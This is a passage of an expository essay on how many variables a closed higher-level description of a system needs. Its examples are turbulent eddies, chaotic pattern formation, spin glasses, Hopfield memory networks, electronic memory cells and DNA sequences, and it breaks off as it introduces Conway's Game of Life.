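In a turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller ones, and these into smaller ones again, until viscosity stops the process. Andrei Kolmogorov worked out the size at which this happens. An eddy of size ℓ and speed v has a kinetic energy of about v² per unit mass and passes it on in about the time it takes to turn over, ℓ/v. Energy therefore moves to smaller sizes at a rate of about v³/ℓ. In a steady flow, energy does not pile up at any size, so this rate is the same for every eddy, including the largest, which have size L and speed U:

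v³/ℓ = U³/L, so v = U(ℓ/L)^(1/3).

Each eddy has its own Reynolds number, vℓ/ν, which equals Re (ℓ/L)^(4/3). Viscosity takes over when this falls to about 1, so the smallest eddies have size

ℓ = L/Re^(3/4).

A cube of side L has room for (L/ℓ)³ = Re^(9/4) eddies of this size, which was Landau's estimate of the number of degrees of freedom, ignoring small factors such as the three components of velocity. At Re = 10⁴, the smallest eddies are a thousandth of L across, and the estimate is 10⁹. In the centimetre-wide channel, each of these eddies is ten micrometres across and contains about 3 × 10¹³ molecules. A cubic centimetre of water has about 3 × 10²² molecules, so describing it by its velocity field takes far fewer variables than tracking every molecule, but still about a billion.

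The smallest eddies stay well above molecular size even in violent flows. *Of Naturalness and Complexity* (2018) gives the example of a very fast car, with a Reynolds number of 10⁷. The eddies range from about a metre down to about ten micrometres, which is still 100 to 1,000 times the molecular scale. The ratio of the smallest eddy to the molecular scale grows as Re^(1/4), so it is greater in a larger flow at the same speed.

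### One unstable wave becomes ten

A system can also need many variables when the driving is weak. Greenside lists three routes to complicated behaviour in driven systems: more interacting components, stronger driving and larger size. We can isolate the effect of size in a simple model of a system that has just started to form stripes, like convection rolls near onset. A weak wave in this model grows at the rate

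ε − (k² − 1)²,

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength and ε measures how far the system is above its threshold. A wave grows if k² differs from 1 by less than √ε. For ε = 0.01, k has to lie between about 0.949 and 1.049.

A whole number of waves must fit around a ring. If the ring has length 20π, k must be a multiple of 0.1, and only k = 1 is in the growing range. On a ring of length 200π, k can be any multiple of 0.01, and ten waves grow, with k from 0.95 to 1.04. A ring of length 2,000π has a hundred growing waves. In a square sheet, where waves can also point in different directions, the number of growing waves increases with the area, from about 30 for a side of 20π to about 3,100 for a side of 200π.

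The longer ring also lacks the gap in rates that slaving requires. On the short ring, the growing wave grows at a rate of 0.01, and its nearest neighbours decay at 0.026 and 0.034. On the ring of length 200π, the wave with k = 0.94 decays at only 0.0035, more slowly than the fastest wave grows, so no single wave can determine the others.

Even when many waves grow, the long-run motion may be simple, because the waves compete once they are strong. Karimi, Huang and Paul (2011), in *Exploring Spiral Defect Chaos in Generalized Swift-Hohenberg Models with Mean Flow*, simulated stripe-forming models of this type with an added large-scale drift. The pattern slowly settled into large, almost motionless targets of concentric rings when the drift was weak, but moved chaotically when the drift was strong enough. A settled pattern in a wide system may still take many numbers to describe, but its active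 count is zero.

### Measuring the dimension of chaos

To count the variables that go on varying, physicists use *Lyapunov exponents*. Start two copies of a chaotic system in almost the same state. The difference between them grows on average like e^(λ₁t), where λ₁ is the largest exponent. A small area of nearby starting states grows at the rate λ₁ + λ₂, a small volume at λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃, and so on. In a system that dissipates energy, the later exponents are negative and the running total eventually falls below zero. The *Lyapunov dimension* is the number of exponents that brings the total to exactly zero, counting a fraction of the last one:

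D = K + (λ₁ + … + λ_K)/|λ_(K+1)|,

where K is the largest number of exponents whose sum is not negative. In Lorenz's three-variable model at 28 times the critical heating, the exponents are about 0.91, 0 and −14.6, so D = 2 + 0.91/14.6 ≈ 2.06.

*Spatiotemporal chaos* is irregular in space as well as in time. In 1982 David Ruelle conjectured that the dimension of such a system should be proportional to its volume, a property physicists call *extensive* chaos. *Microextensive Chaos of a Spatially Extended System* (Tajima and Greenside, 2001) explains that distant parts of the system hardly affect each other, so each contributes its own variables to the total. If two identical halves were completely independent, every exponent would appear twice in the list for the whole, and D would double.

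Paul Manneville tested the idea in 1985 on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with ν = 1. For lengths L from 50 to 400, he found that the dimension was D = 0.230L − 2.70. His lengths were at least 50 apart, so he could have missed jumps in the dimension each time the system had room for another unstable wave. Tajima and Greenside therefore lengthened the system from 78 to 93 in increments of 0.5, much shorter than a typical cell of the pattern, which is about 9 long. The dimension rose along a straight line, with errors of at most 0.05%, and did not jump, although about four new unstable waves should have appeared over this range. The behaviour was less regular at lengths between 50 and 75, where chaotic states alternated with steady and repeating ones.

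For real fluids, the best evidence comes from simulated convection. In 2000, David Egolf and colleagues simulated layers heated to 1.8 times the threshold, in square boxes 48, 56 and 64 times as wide as they were deep. Duggleby and Paul (2009), in *The consequences of finite-time proper orthogonal decomposition*, report that the dimension was about 80 in the largest box. That is about 0.019 for each square patch as wide as the layer is deep, which implies about 44 in the smallest box. Egolf's boxes had no side walls. Paul, Einarsson and colleagues (2007), in *Extensive chaos in Rayleigh-Benard convection*, came closer to experimental conditions by simulating cylinders with radii of 4.72 to 15 times the depth. At 3.5 times the threshold, the dimension grew in proportion to the area once the radius exceeded about seven depths.

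In *Quantifying Spatiotemporal Chaos in Rayleigh-Bénard Convection*, Karimi and Paul (2012) kept the radius of the fluid layer fixed at ten times its depth and varied the heating. The dimension rose from about 23 to about 50 as the heating increased from 3.5 to 5.3 times the threshold for convection. They also varied the Prandtl number, which compares how fast viscosity evens out motion with how fast heat spreads. At 3.5 times the threshold, the dimension fell to zero when the Prandtl number reached 2, and the convection rolls settled into a stationary pattern. Karimi and Paul acknowledge that the Lyapunov exponents used to calculate the dimension cannot be measured directly in a laboratory, so the evidence for extensive chaos in convection rests on simulations and on cruder counts taken from photographs.

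The dimension grows with system size, but Tajima and Greenside found that the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, does not. Forecasts therefore last about as long in a large system as in a smaller one, roughly 1/λ₁. Forecasters can predict Earth's weather for about two weeks. In Greenside's thought experiment, a much larger Earth with the same kind of atmosphere would need more variables to describe, but its weather would be no harder to predict.

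The same exponent limits how long the velocity field stays closed. The random motion of molecules slightly disturbs the smallest eddies, and chaos magnifies the disturbance. Someone who knew the state of every molecule could in principle forecast a particular turbulent flow for longer than someone who knew only the field. The field is therefore closed only over shorter times, or for statistics such as the average drag on a car.

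Computing all the exponents is impractical for turbulence at high Reynolds numbers, but mathematicians can prove an upper bound on the dimension. *The number of degrees of freedom of three-dimensional Navier–Stokes turbulence* (Tran, 2009) shows that the running total of exponents turns negative after at most about Re^(9/4) of them, if the flow stays smooth. This matches Landau's estimate, although Tran defines Re using a slightly unusual average of the rate of energy loss. Earlier proofs gave bounds of Re³ and Re^(18/5), using other definitions of Re.

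### Averages that do not close

An engineer who designs a wing cannot follow a billion variables or more and usually needs only averages. The obvious approach is to split the velocity at each point into an average and a fluctuation, then average the equations, but the product term, (u·∇)u, makes this difficult. If the speed at some point is 9 metres per second half the time and 11 the other half, its average is 10 and the average of its square is 101. If the speed alternates between 5 and 15 instead, the average is still 10, but the average square is 125. The excess over 100, the square of the average, represents momentum that the fluctuations carry, which physicists call the *Reynolds stress*. In three dimensions it has six components at every point.

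The average velocity does not determine the Reynolds stress, because averaging discards the fluctuations. We can derive an equation for the stress from the Navier–Stokes equations, but it contains averages of products of three fluctuations. The equation for those contains products of four, and the sequence never ends. This is the *closure problem* of turbulence. The upper level is nearly closed with a billion variables, but not with the much shorter list of averages.

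The proof of the singularity relies on the same effect. Lei and Ren describe small, rapid pulses added to the flow, whose averaged products supply exactly the stress the larger motion needs to keep speeding up.

Molecules carry momentum as eddies do, but a molecule in air travels a far shorter distance between collisions than the width of the smallest eddy. The momentum that molecules carry therefore depends only on how the velocity changes nearby, and a single constant, the viscosity, can summarise that dependence. Engineers often treat small eddies as an extra viscosity too. But turbulent eddies come in every size between ℓ and L, so some of the motion that an engineer averages away is about as large and as slow as the changes in the average. Without a gap in size and speed between the two, the average flow cannot determine the fluctuations.

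Researchers now train neural networks to fill in the missing stress, and the results depend heavily on how they build the network into the equations. *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (2026) describes a network that adjusts the coefficients of a formula derived from physics. After training on flow through a duct, it worked without retraining on flow over hills, where the fluid separates from the surface and later rejoins it. Its average error over five hill shapes was 4.6 times smaller than with the standard version of the formula. Other learned closures with the same training did far worse on the hills, and several had errors ten to a hundred times larger than the standard formula's.

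*Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training* (2026) reports a test with six blunt shapes, including a circle and a square, at a Reynolds number of 10⁴. Each closure was trained on five shapes and then predicted the flow around the sixth. All four closures beat a standard engineering model on every measure of the flow field. The worst was the local one, which computes the stress at each point only from the flow at that point, as we would expect if the stress also depends on what happened to the fluid upstream. The researchers expect their closures to work at other Reynolds numbers, but they tested only one.

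The difficulty arises partly because the relation between the average flow and the stress changes from one kind of flow to another, sometimes abruptly, according to *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025). Accurate training data for every kind of flow are also hard to obtain. The field had no standard test, so McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) set up a common benchmark in *The Closure Challenge*, with cases that require a closure to handle new shapes and Reynolds numbers. Learned closures can improve predictions of average flow, sometimes well outside their training data, but nobody has found one that closes the averages for turbulence in general.

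### When fewer variables are enough

Counting eddies or waves can overstate the number of variables that a closed description needs. A common method finds fixed patterns that can be added together to reproduce most of the variation in a flow. Duggleby and Paul applied it to one image of convection rolls, rotated through a full circle. The method needed 47 patterns to account for 90% of the variation, although a single number, the angle, would have described it. For real convection data, the method's count was about 20 times the Lyapunov dimension.

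Inertial manifolds are the best-understood way to describe a system with fewer variables. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, for example, has an eight-dimensional one at L = 22. Inertial manifolds extend slaving from a few order parameters to a possibly long list, so that the long waves determine every shorter one. Ding and colleagues note that mathematicians have established finite-dimensional inertial manifolds for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation (a standard model of oscillating patterns) and some reaction–diffusion systems.

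Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni trained a neural network to rebuild the whole field of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with L = 44 and ν = 0.1, from only its 29 longest waves, which take 58 numbers. The network did so accurately, but the errors were noticeably larger with 28 waves. Simply deleting the shorter waves gave a poor copy of the field. The shorter waves therefore contribute to the field, but the longer ones determine them.

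Several counts of active variables are available for this equation, and with ν = 1 they differ by more than a factor of three at the same length:

| What we count | Growth with length | L = 100 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Lyapunov exponents | 0.14L − 1.5 | about 12 | about 26 |
| Lyapunov dimension | 0.230L − 2.70 | 20 | 43 |
| Unstable modes | L/π | 32 | 64 |
| Waves needed for the inertial manifold, two numbers each | 0.41L | 41 | 82 |

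The top two rows come from systems with fixed ends and the last from a loop, but the difference matters little at these lengths. *Hyperbolic decoupling of tangent space and effective dimension of dissipative systems* (2011) reports a similar slope of 0.44 for the number of entangled directions of motion, which should equal the dimension of the inertial manifold. The manifold needs more dimensions than the chaotic motion because it must be a smooth surface containing all of that motion. A knotted loop of string, for example, is one-dimensional but does not fit in a flat sheet without crossing itself. For a closed description, we want the manifold's dimension.

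Nobody has proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations have an inertial manifold. Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni note that the method based on entangled directions does not extend to these equations. They also cite studies in which neural networks compressed simulated flows, including convection, into fewer variables than the usual count of modes. *Master-modes in 3D turbulent channel flow* (2008) found that in a simulated flow between two plates, the history of a subset of the modes determines the rest. Landau's estimate of 10⁹ may therefore be higher than a closed description needs, although these results do not reduce it to a few variables.

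Networks that only reconstruct a snapshot may also leave out something needed for prediction, because variables that determine the whole field at one moment need not follow a simple law over time. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the networks and the Lyapunov exponents gave nearly the same number of variables, which suggests that reconstruction and prediction have the same requirements in that case.

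Another approach is to describe a flow by its *coherent structures*, recognisable features that last for a while, such as vortices or breaks in a pattern of rolls. In Egolf's convection simulations, the disorder came mainly from brief local events in which rolls broke or joined. *The Dynamical Dimension of Defects in Spatiotemporal Chaos* found that, in a simpler model, each such defect contributed between one and two degrees of freedom, but the slower variations between defects also contributed many. A list of defects would therefore leave out much of the motion, and in a large, uniform system it would also grow with the area.

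## What happens when the parts are all different or store memories?

Every parcel of a turbulent fluid obeys the same equations with the same viscosity. Spin glasses are magnets that lack this uniformity. Dissolving a little manganese in molten copper and cooling the alloy quickly produces a spin glass in which the manganese atoms sit at random places. The distance between two manganese atoms determines whether their spins tend to align or point in opposite directions, so each pair has its own coupling.

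When the alloy is cold, its spins freeze in directions with no regular pattern. In *50 years of spin glass theory*, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (2025) recall that the freezing seemed gradual until 1972, when Vincent Cannella and John Mydosh found that it became sharper as they reduced the applied magnetic field. That suggested a phase transition into an unknown kind of order.

### Frustration in a triangle

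Take three spins, each up or down, with a coupling between each pair that favours opposite directions. If the first spin is up and the second is down, the third must match one of them, so at least one coupling is unsatisfied. Physicists call this *frustration*. It occurs on any loop in which an odd number of couplings favour opposite directions.

Suppose the couplings have strengths 1, 0.9 and 0.8. A pair lowers the energy by its strength if its spins are opposite and raises it by as much if they agree. In the best arrangement, only the weakest pair agrees, and the energy is −1 − 0.9 + 0.8 = −1.1. If only the middle pair agrees, the energy is −0.9, and if only the strongest agrees, it is −0.7. Flipping all three spins does not change the energy, so each of these arrangements has a mirror image, as in an ordinary magnet. But no symmetry turns the best arrangement into the second best, and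 their energies are close only because the strengths happen to be close. A large sample contains very many interlocking loops, and it may have many low-energy arrangements that differ in a large share of their spins.

### Comparing two copies

Magnetisation cannot show whether the spins have frozen, because roughly as many freeze up as down and the average is near zero either way. In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson proposed averaging each spin over time, squaring the result, then averaging over all the spins. In a hot sample each spin spends half its time up and half down, so this measure is zero. In a frozen sample it is positive, whichever way each spin points. A positive value shows that the spins have frozen, but not which pattern they froze in.

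For one special kind of random magnet, a single number does describe the pattern. Each site i has a hidden sign ξᵢ, either +1 or −1, and the coupling between sites i and j is ξᵢξⱼ. The couplings look random, but no loop is frustrated, because each hidden sign appears twice in the product of the couplings around the loop. If we swap "up" and "down" wherever ξᵢ is −1, we get an ordinary magnet whose magnetisation is the degree of agreement with the hidden pattern.

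A frustrated magnet has no hidden pattern that satisfies every coupling. Physicists therefore compare its states with one another. The *overlap* between two states a and b of N spins is

q = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢᵃ sᵢᵇ.

Identical states have an overlap of 1, mirror images −1, and unrelated states about 0. If two states of 1,000 spins agree at 700 sites and differ at 300, the overlap is 0.4. To measure a sample's overlaps, a physicist simulates two independent copies, called *replicas*, with the same couplings. In an ordinary magnet below its critical temperature, the overlap is always close to m² or −m², where m is the magnetisation.

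### Parisi's function

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick introduced a simplified spin glass in 1975 in which every spin interacts with every other through random couplings of typical size 1/√N. They solved it by assuming that any two replicas have the same overlap, so that one number describes the frozen phase. But at low temperature their solution can have negative entropy, which is impossible because entropy is the logarithm of a number of arrangements. Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless then showed that the solution was unstable (Chatterjee, 2026, *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*).

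Another approach, by Thouless, Anderson and Richard Palmer, keeps a separate average mᵢ for each spin. With no outside field,

mᵢ = tanh( (β/√N) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ mⱼ − β²(1 − q) mᵢ ),

where β is 1/kT, gᵢⱼ is the random number that sets the coupling between i and j, and q is the average of the squares mᵢ². The last term removes the part of the neighbours' influence that spin i itself caused. Weiss's step from N equations to one is not available here, and physicists expect the N equations to have many solutions at low temperature, one for each state in which the magnet can freeze.

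In 1979 Giorgio Parisi replaced the single overlap with a series of steps. He sorted replicas into groups, the groups into larger groups, and so on, with a different overlap at each level. With infinitely many levels, the steps become a function that gives, for every value q, the fraction x of pairs of replicas whose overlap, ignoring sign, is at most q. For example, if x is 0.25 at q = 0.3, a quarter of the pairs have an overlap of 0.3 or less, ignoring sign.

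The groups within groups also restrict the overlaps among any three states. If one state has an overlap of 0.7 with a second and 0.3 with a third, the second and third must also have an overlap of 0.3. Similarly, two siblings in a family tree are equally distant from their cousin.

Mathematicians needed decades to confirm this. Francesco Guerra proved that Parisi's formula for the free energy is a bound on the true value, and Michel Talagrand proved in 2006 that the two are equal. In *The Parisi ultrametricity conjecture* (2011), Dmitry Panchenko proved the tree structure for models whose overlaps satisfy a certain set of identities. In *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, Lopatto (2026) proved that with no outside field, the overlaps fill the whole interval from zero to a maximum at every temperature below the critical one. This ruled out the possibility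 that the function had only a few steps at some temperatures. The maximum carries more than 41% of the weight. In Parisi's picture, the weight at the maximum is the chance that both replicas are in the same state or in mirror-image states. In *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field*, Lopatto (2026) showed that with an outside field, the interval starts above zero. Large language models helped to find the arguments in both of Lopatto's papers.

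### The dispute over three dimensions

In a real alloy, spins interact mainly with others nearby. The standard model, the Edwards–Anderson model, puts the spins on a cubic grid with random couplings between neighbours. Nobody has proved that it has an ordered phase at any temperature above absolute zero. In *Positive-temperature spin-glass order on the three-dimensional Migdal–Kadanoff lattice*, Pei (2026) proved that such a phase exists on a lattice physicists often substitute for the cubic grid, built by repeatedly replacing each link with four parallel branches of two links. Order exists there at every temperature up to 0.857, in units of the typical coupling, and in simulations the transition occurs at about 0.88. Earlier proofs for random, frustrated couplings needed more than 10¹⁸ branches.

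Most physicists accept, based on simulations, that the cubic model freezes, but they hold four main positions on the frozen phase. These differ on what happens when a large share of the spins flips. The free energy may rise by an amount that stays bounded as the sample grows, or by an amount that increases without limit. The boundary around the flipped spins may fill space, passing through a fixed fraction of all the links, or it may pass through a fraction that shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

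| Picture | Does the cost stay bounded? | Does the boundary fill space? |
|---|---|---|
| Parisi's (replica symmetry breaking) | Yes | Yes |
| Droplet | No | No |
| Chaotic pairs | No | Yes |
| "Trivial–non-trivial" | Yes | No |

In the droplet picture, a three-dimensional spin glass is much like the disguised magnet. It has one frozen pattern and its mirror image, and agreement with that pattern is an adequate order parameter at a given temperature. In Parisi's picture, the spin glass has many unrelated states.

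Chilin, Marinari and colleagues (2026), in *On the true low-energy excitations of the three-dimensional spin glass*, simulated cubes of up to 18 × 18 × 18 spins at about a fifth of the transition temperature. In small cubes the boundary seemed not to fill space, but its estimated dimension rose with the size of the cube, and the simplest reading of the trend is that the dimension reaches 3. They favour Parisi's picture (he is a co-author), but their largest cube has only 5,832 spins. Experiments can't settle the matter either, because a real spin glass never reaches equilibrium in its frozen phase. The largest region in which its spins have become organised is about 200 atomic spacings across.

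There is rigorous evidence that the mean-field picture does not fully carry over to finite dimensions. *Self-averaging of replica overlaps in the random field Edwards-Anderson model* (2026) proves that, if every spin also feels a random outside field, the overlap settles to a single value in any finite dimension, for almost all strengths of the couplings and the field, unlike in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model with a random field. The proof does not cover the case without a field. *Absence of σ-criticality in Short-Range Spin Glasses* (Newman and Stein, 2026) rules out one mechanism that would have implied many lowest-energy states at absolute zero, but the number of such states is still unknown.

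Wang (2026), in *Chaos picture of spin glasses*, argues that both camps are partly right because they count different things. A sample may have very many states, of which only a few have appreciable probability. Wang defines an effective number of states, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the probability of each state. For three states with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this number is 2.2, and adding a thousand states of negligible probability would hardly change it. But the probabilities shift as the sample cools, and a state that is negligible at one temperature can dominate at another, so predicting the effect of cooling requires including the negligible states too. Wang's account is heuristic and relies on simulations of modest size.

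### A network that stores memories

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of simplified neurons that has the same equations as a spin glass, except that its couplings store information. Each of the N neurons is either active (+1) or silent (−1). A memory, or pattern, is a list of N such values, and ξᵢ^μ is the value for neuron i in pattern μ. The storage rule sets the coupling between two different neurons to

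Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ.

Each stored pattern raises the coupling between two neurons if they match and lowers it if they differ. To recall a memory, we start the network in a damaged copy of it. Each neuron adds up the values of the others, weighted by the couplings, and takes the sign of the total. After a few rounds, the network usually repairs the damage.

With a single pattern, this is the disguised magnet again. With more patterns the loops become frustrated, because different patterns pull the same neuron in different directions. We then need an overlap for each pattern:

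m^μ = (1/N) Σⱼ ξⱼ^μ σⱼ,

where σⱼ is the present value of neuron j. An appendix to *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) rewrites the update rule in terms of these overlaps. If each neuron also counts its own present value by the same rule (Hopfield left out this small term), the new value of neuron i is the sign of

Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ m^μ.

This formula depends on the neurons' present values only through the overlaps. If the neurons update together, the patterns and the present overlaps therefore determine all the next overlaps. A network with 1,000 neurons and 100 patterns has a closed upper level of 100 variables.

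The network can store only a limited number of patterns. Suppose it is in pattern 1 and the patterns are random. The input to each neuron is then the correct value, of size 1, plus *crosstalk* from the other 99 patterns. Each of these overlaps the present state by only about 0.03, but together they add a random amount of typical size √(99/1,000) ≈ 0.31. A neuron switches to the wrong value if the crosstalk exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. That is more than three times the typical size, so it happens to fewer than one neuron in a thousand. With 200 patterns, the typical crosstalk is 0.45, and about a dozen neurons switch to the wrong value in the first round. Their errors increase the crosstalk in the next round, and the network eventually loses the pattern.

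Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in the mid-1980s that the storage limit of a Hopfield network is about 0.138 patterns per neuron, or 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) says that the network keeps nearly all the patterns below this threshold and loses nearly all of them above it. The calculation assumed the same kind of single-overlap solution that fails in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, but the resulting error is small here. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* reports that later work with Parisi's method gave 0.144 and then 0.1382.

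The limit holds when the patterns are random and unrelated, the network uses this storage rule, and recall can get a few neurons wrong. If recall has to be perfect, the number of patterns the network can store per neuron falls in proportion to 1/log N as the number of neurons, N, grows, according to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024). Newer networks with a different energy function can store far more. Once there are more patterns than neurons, there are also more overlaps than neurons, so describing the network by its overlaps no longer simplifies anything.

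The growth of the upper level also depends on how many patterns the network stores. If a network always stores three patterns, it has three overlaps whatever its size. If it stores 0.1 patterns per neuron, the number of overlaps grows in proportion to its size, so a network of a million neurons has 100,000 of them.

### Three numbers or a hundred?

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky did not track a hundred overlaps. Their theory has only three numbers: the overlap m with the pattern being recalled, Edwards and Anderson's measure of freezing, and the combined strength of all the other overlaps. When the neurons follow the sign rule without random errors, the equations for these numbers reduce to one:

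erf(y) = y ( √(2α) + (2/√π) e^(−y²) ), with m = erf(y).

Here α is the number of patterns per neuron, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 at y = 0 towards 1. At α = 0.1 the solution is m = 0.998, so the network recalls a pattern with about one wrong neuron in a thousand. As α increases to about 0.138, m falls slowly to 0.967, or about 17 wrong neurons in a thousand. Beyond that, the only solution is m = 0. The theory needs three numbers, however many neurons the network has.

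That makes the upper level look low-dimensional after all. On this view, three well-chosen averages replace the hundred overlaps, much as averages replace the positions of molecules in a gas. Much of what people want to know about such a network follows from these three numbers, including how many memories fit and how many errors to expect. These quantities are nearly the same in every large network with random patterns.

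But the three numbers fail the test of closure for a particular network. The network with 100 memories can start in two states that both have an overlap of 0.4 with memory 7. In the first state, the other 99 overlaps are small and random, and the overlap with memory 7 rises to about 0.8 in one round. The second state also has an overlap of 0.55 with memory 30, and the overlap with memory 7 falls to about 0.3 because the network is moving towards memory 30. Treating the other memories as random noise of a typical size works only in the first case. To predict what happens from any starting state, an observer has to know which memories are competing, and any of the hundred could be.

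Prediction requires all hundred variables only while the outcome is undecided, which is also when prediction is most useful. Once the network has settled close to a memory, the name of that memory is enough to predict that it will stay there, and a name with 100 possible values is a single variable. A network can also settle into a state that resembles none of its memories, and then no memory's name describes it.

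In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass, individual samples differ more from typical behaviour than they do in an ordinary magnet. Large samples of an ordinary magnet at the same temperature have the same magnetisation, apart from its sign. In a spin glass, the distribution of overlaps in one sample has separate peaks whose positions and heights differ from sample to sample, however large the samples are. *Spin Glasses* contrasts this distribution with the average over many samples, which is smooth and is what Parisi's function describes.

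Parisi's order parameter is a function that takes infinitely many numbers to specify, but it depends only on the temperature and the outside field. Different samples at the same temperature and field therefore have the same function, and it can't be used to predict which way a given spin in a particular sample points. So it does not show that a sample's upper level needs many variables. Evidence for that has to come from the sample's own states, through the probabilities that Shalizi and Moore proposed as its macrostate and the frozen pattern of each state.

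The low-dimensional theory therefore cannot replace the long list of variables. Its three numbers describe what a randomly chosen network will probably do, but predicting a given network takes one variable for each memory the network could still retrieve, plus a set of constants. For 100 patterns of 1,000 neurons, these constants are 100,000 signs. Someone who models a Hopfield network has them because they chose the patterns, but a neuroscientist who records from real neurons has to find the patterns first.

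## Can programs, sequences and cellular automata form an upper level with many variables?

A Hopfield network stores all its memories in the same couplings, so the memories interfere with each other. A computer memory avoids this by giving each bit its own switch. The switch settings in a computer memory of a billion bits (125 megabytes) form an upper level with a billion variables.

### How a switch holds one bit

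Freitas, Proesmans and Esposito (2021), in *Reliability and entropy production in non-equilibrium electronic memories*, modelled the kind of cell that nearly all processors use for their internal memory. It consists of two inverters in a loop, each a small circuit whose output voltage is high when its input is low, and vice versa. If the first inverter's output is high, the second's is low, which keeps the first one high. The opposite arrangement is equally stable.

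Two voltages describe the cell, one at the output of each inverter. The power supply provides +V and −V. If V is below about 18 millivolts at room temperature, both voltages settle at zero. At higher V the zero state is unstable, and one voltage goes up while the other goes down. *Stochastic thermodynamic bounds on logical circuit operation* (2022) classifies this change as a pitchfork bifurcation, in which two stable states replace one, as in the reduced laser equation. The cell is also a dissipative structure, because it loses its bit when the power stops.

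The loop corrects small errors. Suppose the supply is ±104 millivolts, so the outputs rest at almost exactly +104 and −104, and a disturbance moves the lower one to −26. According to the model's equations, the other inverter still produces about +100 from this weakened input, which is enough to bring the disturbed output back to −104.

We read the bit by checking whether the first output is negative. This coarse-graining turns two voltages into one of two values. Differences between voltage pairs with the same bit value soon die out, so knowing them hardly improves a forecast of the bit.

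Electrons pass through the transistors at random moments, and a long, unlikely sequence of these passages can flip the bit. The error rate contains a factor that shrinks very quickly as the supply voltage rises. If one electron changes a voltage by 2.6 millivolts, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at ±52 millivolts and about 2 × 10⁻⁴² at ±104 millivolts. The current stays roughly constant, so doubling the voltage doubles the power. Freitas and colleagues say that the error rate falls exponentially with the square of the dissipation.

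A billion cells make a billion times as many errors as one cell, but in this model raising the supply voltage by about 9% cancels the increase. An upper level can therefore gain a great many variables without becoming much less reliable. (The model treats all transistors as identical, which real ones are not.)

### Why independent control matters

A program can set any bit in a billion-bit memory without disturbing the rest, so the memory can be in any of 2^1,000,000,000 states, a number with about 301 million digits. If the memory cells influenced one another as the spins in a cold magnet do, they would line up and together store a single bit.

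The memory's contents form a closed level, like the software that Rosas and colleagues describe, even if the program is chaotic. If the program simulates the weather, a change in one bit may eventually alter most of the others, but the upper-level description includes that change because its variables are the bits. In a turbulent fluid, chaos also magnifies disturbances from the molecules, whereas the memory's inverters remove nearly all such disturbances before they can change a bit.

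### Sequences that energy does not choose

A crystal repeats one unit, so a short description covers all of it. Nine years before James Watson and Francis Crick announced the structure of DNA, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger (1944) proposed in *What is Life* that a gene is an "aperiodic" solid, in which each group of atoms has its own role. To show how much such a solid could store, he extended the Morse code, in which two signs in groups of up to four give 30 combinations. Five signs in groups of up to 25 give about 3.7 × 10¹⁷.

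He also explained why a gene lasts. Changing the arrangement of its atoms means crossing an energy barrier, and the arrangement's lifetime grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. A barrier of 30 kT gives a lifetime of a tenth of a second, one of 50 kT gives 16 months, and one of 60 kT gives 30,000 years. Unlike a memory cell, such a molecule keeps its information without a power supply.

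Anderson called this type of order "information-bearing crystallinity". The structure is regular enough to be read, but its units can differ from place to place. His examples were DNA, a line of type and a film. He thought regularity in time can play the same role, since all computing machines use timed pulses.

Each position in a strand of DNA holds one of four bases, so a strand of n bases has 4ⁿ possible sequences, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for 100 bases. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968) that DNA can carry a message only because the binding energies do not favor one sequence. If one base had an energy 5 kT lower than the others at every position, it would occupy 98% of the positions in equilibrium, and each position would carry 0.17 bits instead of 2. Polanyi knew that real DNA falls somewhat short of this ideal, but he set this aside.

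A magnet has an order parameter because its spins have lower energy when aligned, which leaves only their shared direction free to vary. No such quantity can summarize a DNA sequence. To predict the sequence of a copy, we need the whole list of bases, and that list is enough apart from occasional copying errors.

### Constraints

Pattee (2001) argues in *The Physics of Symbols* that storing a memory requires alternative states with the same energy, and that using it requires a physical structure that lets the stored state control something else. He calls such structures constraints, and his examples include switches, latches and enzymes.

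A train on a track, for example, can only move forwards or backwards, so one number gives its position along a route. Ten sets of points may have 1,024 settings, and the laws of mechanics do not determine which one the signaller chose. We have to list the settings as well as describe the train's motion.

DNA works similarly. Pattee notes that the processes that copy and translate it handle every sequence in the same way, and that differences between sequences have no distinct physical effects until the resulting proteins fold.

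Polanyi went much further, arguing that living things, like machines, are irreducible to physics and chemistry because their design "harnesses" physical laws without following from them. The premise is right, but it also applies to much of ordinary physics. For example, the laws of magnetism do not determine where the walls between magnetised regions lie, so we measure their positions. The argument shows that a description of an organism has to include its sequence, but it does not show that the atoms follow any additional law.

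Pattee's version is more careful. He accepts that detailed microscopic laws could in principle describe a constraint. This description would account completely for how the atoms move, but it would no longer distinguish the part that controls from the part it controls.

### The Game of Life

We can study many-variable levels more exactly in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change in steps by the same rule. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

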